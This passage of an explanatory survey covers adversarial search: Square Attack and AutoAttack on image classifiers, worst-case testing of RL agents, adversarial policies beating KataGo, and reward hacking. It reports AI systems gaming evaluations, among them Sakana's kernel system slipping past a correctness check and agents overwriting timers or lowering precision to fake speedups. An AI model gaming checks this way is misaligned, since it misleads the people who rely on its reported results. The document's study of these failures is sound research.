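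Using one sign throughout the square helps because neighboring pixels often affect the score in the same direction. If the score has the same slope for every pixel in a square with side $h$, moving the pixels together changes the score in proportion to $h^2$. With random signs, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change is proportional to $h$. For a square 50 pixels wide, using one sign changes the score 2,500 times as much as changing a single pixel, while random signs typically change it about 50 times as much.

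Square Attack's rule for keeping changes can fairly be called crude, but the researchers used a good deal of knowledge about image classifiers in general to design the changes themselves. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the particular model.

### Where it beat gradient attacks

Square Attack beat PGD on an MNIST network that Mądry's group had trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes. Andriushchenko's group attacked it with $\ell_2$ changes instead, which the network's gradients are masked against. With the $\ell_2$ size of the changes limited to 2.5, PGD left 69.2% robust accuracy after one run and 36.0% after 100 restarts. A single run of Square Attack with up to 10,000 queries left 2.4%.

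Not every gradient-free attack achieved this result. SimBA left 75.8% and SignHunter 94.9%, both worse than one run of PGD. SignHunter's $\ell_2$ version tries only changes spread evenly over all the pixels, which is a poor way to use an $\ell_2$ allowance.

The same network held up much better against the $\ell_\infty$ changes it had met in training. Square Attack left 88.25% at a limit of 0.3, while the best known gradient attack left 88.13%. On a second MNIST network, trained with a variant of adversarial training called TRADES, Square Attack left 92.58% and beat the previous best of 93.33%. Many researchers had already attacked both networks with no limit on computation, so matching their results was impressive. It was also expensive, at 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries, or as many as a million queries per image. (TRADES may have made things harder for the gradient attacks. Talluri (2026),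 in *Auto-ART*, relates a 2025 finding that it can mask gradients under some training settings.)

### Logit pairing

Logits are a classifier's raw output scores. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) proposed training a classifier to give similar logits to pairs of images. Adversarial logit pairing pairs each image with its adversarial version. Clean logit pairing uses pairs of unaltered images, which takes much less compute because the trainer doesn't have to run any attacks. Kannan's group found clean logit pairing competitive with adversarial training on two datasets. Logit squeezing, which penalizes large logits, also takes little compute.

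In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained their own models with the two low-compute methods and attacked them with PGD, first with its default settings, then with more and larger steps, and finally with many restarts. Andriushchenko's group later ran Square Attack on the same models, once per image, with up to 20,000 queries. The figures are robust accuracies.

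| Model | PGD, default | PGD, tuned, one run | PGD, tuned, many restarts | SPSA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pairing, MNIST | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 44.8% | 6.1% |
| Squeezing, MNIST | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 54.1% | 2.6% |
| Clean pairing, CIFAR-10 | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 7.2% |

On MNIST, Square Attack found errors that gradient-based attacks found only with far more computation. The 10,000 PGD restarts took 200 steps each, or up to two million gradient computations per image. That is a hundred times Square Attack's query limit, and each gradient takes more computation than a query.

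The CIFAR-10 results are much less favorable to search. One tuned run of PGD with 400 steps did about as well as Square Attack, and 100 restarts did better on both models. The defenses had looked stronger than they were mainly because the default attack took only ten small steps.

Mosbach et al. plotted the loss around some images and found many small peaks, where an attack that follows the gradient gets stuck. SPSA follows an estimated gradient, so it had much the same trouble on MNIST as PGD. Square Attack changes large squares of the image in its early steps, which presumably lets it jump from one peak to another.

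Adversarial logit pairing did better. On MNIST, a model trained with it kept 88.9% accuracy against the strongest PGD attack, about as much as ordinary adversarial training. But on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, tuned PGD with restarts was enough, without random search, to reduce accuracy from 31.8% to 3.6% on a model that Kannan's group had released.

Andriushchenko's group also tested a defense called post-averaging, which averages the classifier's output over random points around the image. PGD had left 88.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 76.1% on ImageNet, while Square Attack left 15.8% and 0.4%. This was a straightforward use of PGD, so a gradient attack adapted to the defense might have done just as well as Square Attack.

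### AutoAttack

The logit pairing results show how far badly chosen attack settings can overstate robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, responded with AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that run without any tuning:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the usual training loss. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation limit. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far.
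- Auto-PGD with a ratio loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. This loss divides one difference between scores by another, so it stays the same if a model multiplies all its scores by a constant. Such scaling can make the gradient of cross-entropy round to zero.
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that produces an error.
- Square Attack, with one run of 5,000 queries.

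An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran the package on 49 models with deterministic defenses. On all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported, and on 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points.

They also reported each attack's result separately, which allows a much broader comparison of search and gradients than a few broken defenses can. Their main results include 28 CIFAR-10 models with $\ell_\infty$ limits of about 8/255. Square Attack was weaker than both FAB and the ratio version of Auto-PGD on 27 of them. On the ten most robust models at exactly 8/255, it left 7 to 10 points more accuracy than the best gradient attack did. The most robust model kept 66.6% accuracy under Square Attack and 59.5% under Auto-PGD with the ratio loss. Running all four attacks lowered the 59.5% by only 0.01 points, or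 one image in 10,000, so the search added almost nothing there. The gradient attack did not have a larger budget, since it took 900 steps while Square Attack used 5,000 queries.

Square Attack compares better with the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD, which it beat on seven of the 28 models. The ratio-loss version did better still on six of those seven. One model kept 89.5% accuracy under the cross-entropy version, 35.8% under Square Attack and 0% under the ratio-loss version. Square Attack would have been very useful to an evaluator who had only the cross-entropy loss, but switching to the ratio loss would usually have helped more.

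Square Attack was the single strongest attack on only one CIFAR-10 model, which uses a defense called k-winners-take-all. This defense keeps only the largest signals in each layer of the network and sets the others to zero, so the output jumps as the input changes. The best gradient attack reduced the model's accuracy to 32.3%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%.

On MNIST, by contrast, Square Attack was the best single attack, or tied for best, on all nine models, and it beat the best gradient attack by as much as 5.6 points. Several of these models have real robustness, so its advantage isn't limited to failed defenses. One of them is proven to have a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Square Attack lowered its accuracy to 93.97%, so a stronger attack could lower it by at most another 0.65 points.

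Square Attack also did worse on every CIFAR-100 and ImageNet model in the study, and on every CIFAR-10 model with an $\ell_2$ limit, so the results on those small black-and-white digits are a poor basis for generalizing.

### RobustBench and black-box attacks in 2025 and 2026

*RobustBench* adopted AutoAttack as its standard test and also uses Square Attack to flag cases where the gradient attacks may have missed adversarial examples. The software prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. When the benchmark's paper came out, only the k-winners-take-all model had triggered the warning. The *RobustBench* team then ran Square Attack on it with 30 restarts instead of one, and its robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%, which showed that the standard test had overestimated it by 11 points.

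The ranking still used AutoAttack in 2026. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 models in the main $\ell_\infty$ category, none published after 2024. The best had a robust accuracy of 75.28%, compared with 59.5% for the best model in Croce and Hein's study, and classified 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, about six points below the best ordinary classifier.

Some of the remaining errors may be due to the altered images rather than the models. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a model with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. People who looked at the altered images that the model got wrong misclassified many of them too. An attack limited to 8/255 can therefore sometimes change what the picture shows, so 100% accuracy is probably not a sensible target.

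AutoAttack is also no longer the strongest test available. Talluri reports that a later gradient attack, Margin Decomposition, beat it on 16 of 20 defended models. In *AttackBench*, Cinà et al. (2025) ranked gradient attacks and advised evaluators to test new defenses with attacks other than the usual ones. Both points concern better gradient attacks, which fits the CIFAR-10 results above.

Square Attack has remained more competitive among attackers who can see only scores. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) still counts it among the most efficient attacks in that setting. Newer attacks often extend or modify it. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) replaces the squares with regions that follow the content of the image. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses SimBA and Square Attack as interchangeable parts of a system that steers an image generator.

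Designers have also begun to build defenses against attacks that rely on scores, such as *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026). Such a defense could be useful to a company that runs a classifier as an online service, where attackers see only the outputs. But making the scores less informative doesn't remove the adversarial inputs, so an evaluator would still need to attack the classifier with full access.

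## Finding failures in maze-solving and game-playing agents

A loop like Square Attack's, which alters the pixels of an image, can also alter an agent's surroundings. An agent here is a program that chooses a series of actions, such as steps through a maze or moves in a game. The agents below learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting themselves to earn more of a numerical reward. An agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, and one run from start to finish is an episode.

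Researchers usually grade an agent by its average reward over randomly generated episodes. An agent can have a high average and still fail almost every time in some rare situation that random episodes may never include.

### Mazes altered step by step

In 2018, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, looked for such situations in a 3D maze game. The agent sees the maze from the inside and has to find a goal, and trained agents had recently matched human players on average. Ruderman's group left the agents alone and searched for a bad layout of the walls:

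$$\min_m \; \mathbb{E}[R(m)],$$

where $R(m)$ is the reward that the agent earns in maze $m$. The search has to use an average because the agent may find the goal in one episode and miss it in the next. The method altered the maze step by step, ran the agent in the new versions, and favored those in which it earned less. It needed no derivatives.

The search found mazes in which the agents failed nearly every time. Random sampling almost never produced such mazes, according to *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019), a summary of this and related work at the AI company DeepMind. The mazes were not especially complicated, and the agents still failed about as often after the researchers removed many of the walls.

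Mazes found by attacking one agent also caused other agents to fail, including agents with very different network designs. This suggests that the cause is more likely something the agents shared, such as a kind of layout that was rare in their training mazes, than a quirk of one network.

This is the clearest success for simple search on agents, but the method it beat was blind sampling. Gradient-based search was hardly an option, because a wall is either there or not, and an ordinary game engine doesn't compute the derivative of the reward with respect to the layout.

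A search like this also needs a rule that keeps the mazes solvable. Google Research's *PAIRED* (2021) describes a second learning agent that built mazes to make the first one fail. It produced a maze with no way to reach the goal, so failing there didn't reveal anything about the first agent's abilities. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) describes the same problem in generating tasks and levels together as training material. Its method, ATLAS, did far better than random sampling, especially when few random combinations were solvable. Mutations that used the structure of the tasks and levels made training faster still, much as squares worked better than scattered pixels in Square Attack.

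### Failures too rare for random testing

Some agents fail so rarely that even a step-by-step search has no signal to guide it. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied two such agents in simulation. (Jonathan Uesato had also led the SPSA study of image defenses.) One agent drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid body, starting from a random standing pose, and failed if it fell over.

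The researchers trained five agents of each kind and measured how many episodes each testing method needed, on average, to find one failure. These figures are medians across the five agents.

| Method | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Rerunning starts that had caused failures in training | No help | 10,000 |
| Search guided by a learned predictor | 5 | 33 |

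In the median case, the guided search needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing on the driving task and 3,100 times fewer on the humanoid task. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall. The agent was trained on fewer episodes than that, so a tester who ran as many episodes as were used in training could easily have concluded that it never fell.

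Ordinary random search would not have helped much with the humanoid, because the test records only whether it fell. A pose that nearly caused a fall scores the same as a safe one, so almost every comparison between two poses is a tie. The maze search, by contrast, could follow the average reward, which presumably drops somewhat before an agent fails completely.

Uesato's group got around this by learning from weaker agents. Early in training, the humanoid falls often, and the researchers had kept records of those falls. They trained a network to predict the chance of failure from the starting condition $x$ and the stage of training $\theta$. To see why this can work, suppose that the true chance splits into two factors:

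$$f(x, \theta) = g(x)\, h(\theta).$$

Here $g$ measures how dangerous a start is, and $h$ measures how fragile the agent is at that stage. The early agents provide plenty of failures for learning $g$. The final agent's $h$ is tiny and hard to estimate, but finding failures doesn't require it, because $h$ multiplies every prediction by the same number and so doesn't change the ranking of the starts.

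The search was then simple best-of-N with a learned score. It drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed. Drawing and scoring candidates takes almost no compute compared with running the agent, so nearly all of the improvement came from the predictor.

The episode counts don't include the time spent training the predictor. Random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall in the median humanoid case, while the guided search took 6 minutes after 70 minutes of training. With training included, the guided search was 61 times faster for the humanoid and 27 times faster for driving. These gains are still large, but much smaller than the 3,100-fold and 198-fold improvements measured in episodes.

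Rerunning old failures is an alternative that takes little compute and needs no predictor. It cut the median for the humanoid by a factor of eleven. But one of the five humanoid agents no longer fell from any of the starts that had once caused a fall, although it still fell from others. The learned predictor has a similar weakness, since it depends on the final agent failing in ways related to how earlier versions failed.

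The same predictor can estimate how often an agent fails. The tester deliberately picks dangerous starts more often than they would normally occur, then gives each failure less weight to compensate:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_t)}{q(x_t)} \, c_t.$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 if the agent failed and 0 if not, $p$ is the start's normal probability, and $q$ is the probability that the tester would pick it. For the humanoid, this method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing. Uesato and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in its training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so the tester could not rank those 36. The guided estimates picked a version more than three times as reliable as the expected choice from random testing.

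### Policies trained by random search

Random search can also train an agent. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, used it on simulated walking and running tasks. Their policies were linear, meaning that they multiply the agent's sensor readings by a table of fixed numbers to get its actions. The method matched the best existing ones in how much experience it needed, and it used at least 15 times less computation than the fastest competitor. (It estimates a direction of improvement from many random changes, so like SPSA it is somewhat more than a loop that keeps whatever helps.)

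*Exploration in Action Space* (2020) attributes this to how few numbers need to be searched. Most reinforcement learning explores by randomizing the agent's actions at every step, which in the paper's example amounts to a random search over 6,000 numbers. Randomizing the policy's parameters instead means searching over only 17. Search did well against rotated images for much the same reason, since the attacker had only three numbers to choose. A large neural network has far more parameters, so this explanation doesn't apply to the game-playing programs below.

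### Opponents that win by playing badly

In a game, an agent's environment includes its opponent, which an attacker can train to exploit that particular agent. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues did this with simulated humanoid robots in *Adversarial Policies* (2019). Their victims had learned by self-play, meaning they played against copies of themselves, which should in principle prepare them for a wide range of opponents. The attacker could change what the victim saw only by moving its own robot.

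The trained adversaries won reliably, but their movements looked random and uncoordinated. In one game, a runner has to get past an opponent trying to block it. *Defending against adversarial policies* shows adversaries in that game lying on their backs or doing the splits.

The adversaries beat these agents with learned movements that look like random flailing and trigger bad responses from the victim. AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that the same victims do well against opponents that act at random, so the adversaries' success is not evidence for blind sampling.

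Further training protected a victim against the adversary it had already faced, but Gleave's group could run the attack again and find a new adversary. Repeated rounds of defense and attack in the blocked-runner game produced several new behaviors.

These humanoids were not very capable, so their weakness might have come from poor play in general. Wang, Gleave and others therefore tested a much stronger target.

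### The ring in KataGo's games

KataGo is the strongest publicly available program for Go, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Before each move, KataGo explores possible continuations with a tree search, and the number of visits measures how much it explores. Without search, its neural network plays at about the level of a weak professional, and with 4,096 visits per move KataGo is much stronger than any human.

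Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first found a trick that involves passing. A game ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, a player gets no points for a region that still contains enemy stones. The adversary left a few stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed too early, and the adversary then passed and won. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The trick arguably exploited the scoring rules more than the way KataGo plays, and it won none of 1,000 games once KataGo was given a simple rule against early passing.

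(The rule also created a new weakness. In some standoffs, whoever moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. The patched KataGo could not pass there, and another adversary learned to set up these standoffs.)

Wang's group then attacked the patched program and found a much more serious flaw. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around some of the adversary's own stones, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo could save the ring for much of this time but doesn't, and its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the whole ring, when the game is already lost.

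The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. More search lowered this rate only slowly, to 82% at one million visits and 72% at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so the true rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Wang's group also ran the largest search on 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to make KataGo somewhat weaker for a given number of visits. Even so, the flaw almost certainly persists with far more search than anybody would normally use.

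The adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. Its wins therefore don't come from general skill.

### How the adversary learned

The attackers found the ring strategy by training a neural network with gradient updates and giving it a tree search, using much the same process that produced KataGo. Nobody found the strategy by crude search. KataGo is therefore evidence that a superhuman program can have a simple weakness, but it is little evidence of whether simple search would have found that weakness.

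Unlike gradient attacks on image classifiers, the attack on KataGo did not compute gradients through the target network. Wang's group could run that network on any position but did not look at its weights. The group used gradients only to train the adversary's own network, which was small and needed about 48 times less computation per position than KataGo's.

The training worked as follows:

1. The adversary starts with random weights and plays many games against a fixed copy of KataGo.
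2. Before each of its moves, the adversary runs a tree search with 600 visits. Whenever the search reaches a position where KataGo would move, it takes the move from KataGo's network instead of assuming that KataGo plays like the adversary.
3. The adversary trains only on its own moves, so it learns to exploit KataGo without learning to imitate it.
4. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a stronger version of KataGo.

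The last step addresses the same problem Uesato's group faced with the humanoid. A network with random weights loses nearly every game against a strong opponent, so it learns almost nothing from the results. Wang's group first trained the adversary against an early, weak version of KataGo and worked up to the latest one, then raised that version's search budget in stages to 131,072 visits. The adversary's network could also learn from lost games, because part of its training was to predict details such as which player would own each point at the end.

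All this took 2,223 GPU-days on Nvidia's V100 chips, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attack probably needed less, since a version trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The passing trick had taken only 0.13% of KataGo's compute.

Wang's group also tried several attacks with fixed, handwritten rules, which are a closer test of crude methods. One won almost half of its games as White against the original KataGo, but none worked well once the passing rule was in place. Discovering the ring strategy seems to have required learning.

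### Winning by hand

Using the strategy is much easier than discovering it. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang's team, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that advantage would be practically certain to beat anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move.

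Without retraining, the computer adversary did much worse against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. Its search still predicted KataGo's moves, which these programs often didn't play. A person who understood the strategy could adapt it, and other players have since used it to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

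The weakness went unnoticed for years, even though it was easy to exploit and many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019.

### Defenses since 2022

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions where the attack was under way. This stopped the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against KataGo, even at only 32 visits. Wang's group then trained the adversary further against the new versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

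Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued by attacking later versions and tried two defenses of their own. In the table, "retrained" means the researchers trained the adversary further against the version it attacked.

| Version attacked | Adversary | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no ring training | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
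| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | New ring attack | 512 | 81% |
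| Program with a vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the rise from 47% to 65% doesn't mean the defense got worse. But the version from December 2023 had more than twice as much training on ring positions as the one from May, and this was clearly not enough. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the new attacks, but Tseng's group still beat the May 2024 version with a larger, more oblong ring.

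In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier board position. The adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that was practically lost. When KataGo searched further, this attack weakened more than the ring attacks did.

Tseng's group built its own first defense by alternating between attack and defense for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then a new adversary trained against the improved defender. By the end, the defender could beat nearly every adversary it had already faced when it used a modest amount of search. The last adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, after training with 26% as much compute as the defender had used in total.

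A separate adversary, which had never played the intermediate defenders, won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defender's compute. But it won only 4% at 4,096 visits, and more training didn't help. The original KataGo had been much easier to beat at high visit counts once an adversary had found the weakness. The nine rounds therefore gave some protection, though mostly against attacks that use little compute on a defender that searches deeply.

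The other defense tested an explanation of the flaw. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. Tseng's group trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, but it lost 78% of games to a retrained ring attack at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

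Convolution is therefore not the cause, or at least not the only one. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that always plays against itself may never meet an opponent that builds these positions on purpose. They propose training against a varied population of opponents but did not test this.

The failures are odd because the attacks look so similar to a human. Most of them vary the size of the ring or the stones inside it, and a person who knows how to defend against one can defend against the others. The programs learned to handle each variant without learning the general idea. Defending against any fixed attack took little compute, but finding the next one took much more. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the defender, so a faster way of finding varied attacks would also let the defender train on many more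 of them.

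## Reward hacking found by evolution and repeated sampling

Unlike Wang's group, which set out to beat KataGo, the researchers in most of the cases below were trying to build something, such as a creature that jumps or a program that runs faster. They wrote a score to measure success and ran a search to maximize it. The search found a way to score well without doing the task, which is called reward hacking.

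Evolution and repeated sampling find reward hacks through much the same search loop as Square Attack, but nobody has to intend the exploit, so there is no attacker to keep out. The weakness is in the scoring rule, so the defense is to write a better one.

### Why search finds flaws in a score

A search that sees only a score has no information about what the score was supposed to measure. Suppose a random candidate is a genuine solution with probability $g$ and an exploit with probability $e$, and both get full marks. Blind sampling that stops at the first full mark then ends with an exploit with probability

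$$\frac{e}{e+g}.$$

If one candidate in 10 million is a genuine solution and one in 100,000 is an exploit, about 99% of the candidates that pass are exploits. Exploits are therefore a bigger problem on hard tasks, where genuine solutions are very rare. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar point about evolutionary search, which can often reach a loophole more easily than the intended result.

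The problem is worse when the exploit outscores every genuine solution, because best-of-N then returns an exploit whenever at least one appears among the $N$ candidates. If the probability $e$ that a candidate is an exploit is one in 100,000, the chance of this is 0.1% for 100 candidates and more than 99.99% for a million, so a scoring rule that works well in a small test can still fail in a long search.

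Evolutionary search also tends to end up wherever high scores are easiest to reach, even though it doesn't draw its candidates independently. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive toward a light, expecting them to steer smoothly. Many of the robots reached the light by spinning instead. A very large share of the possible settings produces spinning, while smooth steering needs a delicate balance between the wheels. Spinning was a legitimate solution, and in some ways better than smooth steering, but the search would have favored it just as much if it had been a cheat.

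### Creatures, an aircraft and a replication test

Lehman's group collected 32 surprising results from researchers who work on evolutionary search. Several of them come from simulated physics.

Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that jump. The first score was the greatest height reached by a creature's center of gravity, and some of the winners were tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, so a motionless tower would no longer score well. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times as high as before, again without jumping. They had a heavy head on top of a long pole, and as they fell headfirst, the foot of the pole swung up into the air.

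In 1997, Robert Feldt used evolution to design the control software for a cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The score rewarded low mechanical stress. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They braked so hard that the simulated force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing.

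In a third case, Charles Ofria was studying small programs that copy themselves and wanted to block any mutation that made them copy faster. After each mutation, the system ran the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose anyway. The test environment always used the same inputs, and programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. Ofria randomized the inputs, but then programs evolved that used their speed-ups only some of the time, so some of them passed the test by luck. Tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment finally worked. The programs were far too simple to recognize a test, but deleting the mutants that copied faster in it was enough to produce behavior that looked like hiding.

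These stories can't be used to estimate how often such exploits occur, because the editors picked them from 90 submissions for being surprising. A suspiciously good score also isn't always a cheat. Babak Hodjat's system once produced a program that seemed to have too few rules to do its job, but Hodjat checked it on every possible input and it was correct. The program relied partly on the order in which the software applied its rules.

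### The Q\*bert bug

The best-measured case from a simulator is the Atari game Q\*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained game-playing networks with an evolution strategy from the 1970s:

1. Start with a neural network that turns the screen image into joystick moves. It has about 1.7 million parameters.
2. Make 798 copies and add random noise to every parameter of each.
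3. Let each copy play one game.
4. Take the noise from the 50 best copies, average it with more weight on the better ones, add the average to the original network, and return to step 2.

They compared this with OpenAI's more elaborate evolution strategy, which uses the scores to estimate a gradient. Each method had three five-hour training runs. The figures are average Q\*bert scores over 30 games.

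| Run | OpenAI's method | Simple method |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 12,775 | 263,242 |
| Middle | 5,075 | 16,673 |
| Worst | 4,300 | 5,137 |

The network from the best run had learned to trigger a bug in Q\*bert. After it finished the first level in a particular way, the game failed to move on to the second. The platforms blinked, and the player collected points by hopping around, seemingly at random, until time ran out. This earned nearly a million points, while the previous record was about 24,000, according to Lehman's group. The game's original developers didn't know about the bug, though they had worked on a different version.

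Hardly any game's score was close to the average of 263,242. In 22 of the 30 games the network failed to trigger the bug and scored low, and the other eight games account for nearly all the points.

Another network found a different exploit. It jumped off the platform when an enemy was close behind, and the enemy followed it and died. The player lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy were enough to earn a new one, so the network kept repeating this.

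Only one of the simple method's three runs reached such scores, which is too little evidence to conclude that it is much better at finding bugs. Across eight games and 24 paired runs, it did significantly better than OpenAI's method nine times and significantly worse seven times. Reinforcement learning researchers sometimes cap the points for any single event, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not. A cap would presumably have made some of these exploits less rewarding.

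### Programs that pass the test without doing the work

Evolutionary search can also write programs, which are usually scored by a set of tests. GenProg, an early system, repairs faulty programs by mutating them and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. Lehman's group describes GenProg's attempt to repair a number-sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched files containing the right answers. One program deleted those files, and the test then gave full marks to that program and all its competitors.

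Newer systems use a language model to suggest changes, which makes the changes much better than random edits. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented such a system for writing kernels, the small programs that carry out basic operations on graphics chips (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, 2025). A language model first translated an operation from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into a kernel. The system then showed several language models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asked for better ones. It tested the new kernels for correctness and speed, and repeated the process.

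Sakana tried this on the 250 tasks in the KernelBench benchmark. It reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's own for 186 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and 50 times or more on a few operations. The publicity emphasized the largest speedups, and the newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes a claim of speedups "as high as 10—100x".

Some of the kernels were fake. According to Import AI, a Twitter user found the problem by examining the published code. Sakana then apologized and admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* reproduces the statement.

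*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, explains a flaw of this kind in KernelBench:

1. The test ran the reference program first, which wrote the right answer into a block of memory.
2. The computer then freed that block and gave it to the new kernel for its own output.
3. If the kernel wrote only part of its output, the rest of the right answer was still there.
4. The test read the block, found the right answer, and passed the kernel.

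A kernel that does almost nothing takes almost no time, so it gets an enormous speedup. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists kernels that do no work among common exploits. *Kevin* fixed this by running the new kernel before the reference program.

Sakana's researchers later studied such loopholes themselves and, according to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), found cheating kernels with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. Some of these kernels had stored the outputs for particular test inputs. The largest speedups in the original announcement fall in the same range, so they are the most suspect, though a few fake results would hardly have changed the median.

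Reinforcement learning also produces reward hacking. *CUDA-L1* (2025) used it to train a model to write faster kernels, and the model learned to move work onto extra processing queues that KernelBench's timer didn't cover. The benchmark recorded an 18-fold speedup even though the code ran no faster.

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, or 14.5% of the total, for exploits. The most common exploit, found in 6.4% of all submissions, was to compute with less precise numbers than the task required and convert the result back at the end. Another 3.3% overwrote the functions that measure time. The true share of exploits may be higher, since these figures include only those that the benchmark's checks caught.

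The second result comes from *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), which describes a search for a rule to save memory in language models. The rule had to rank the items in a model's working memory and keep only the most useful ones. Two of the first four runs scored 95.6, the same as a model that kept everything. The rules from these runs did keep everything, because a mutation had removed the few characters of code that cut the list to the allowed length, and the evaluator never checked the length. The mutation was probably just a typing error, but the scoring rule rewarded it, so the search kept it.

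### Loopholes in mathematics

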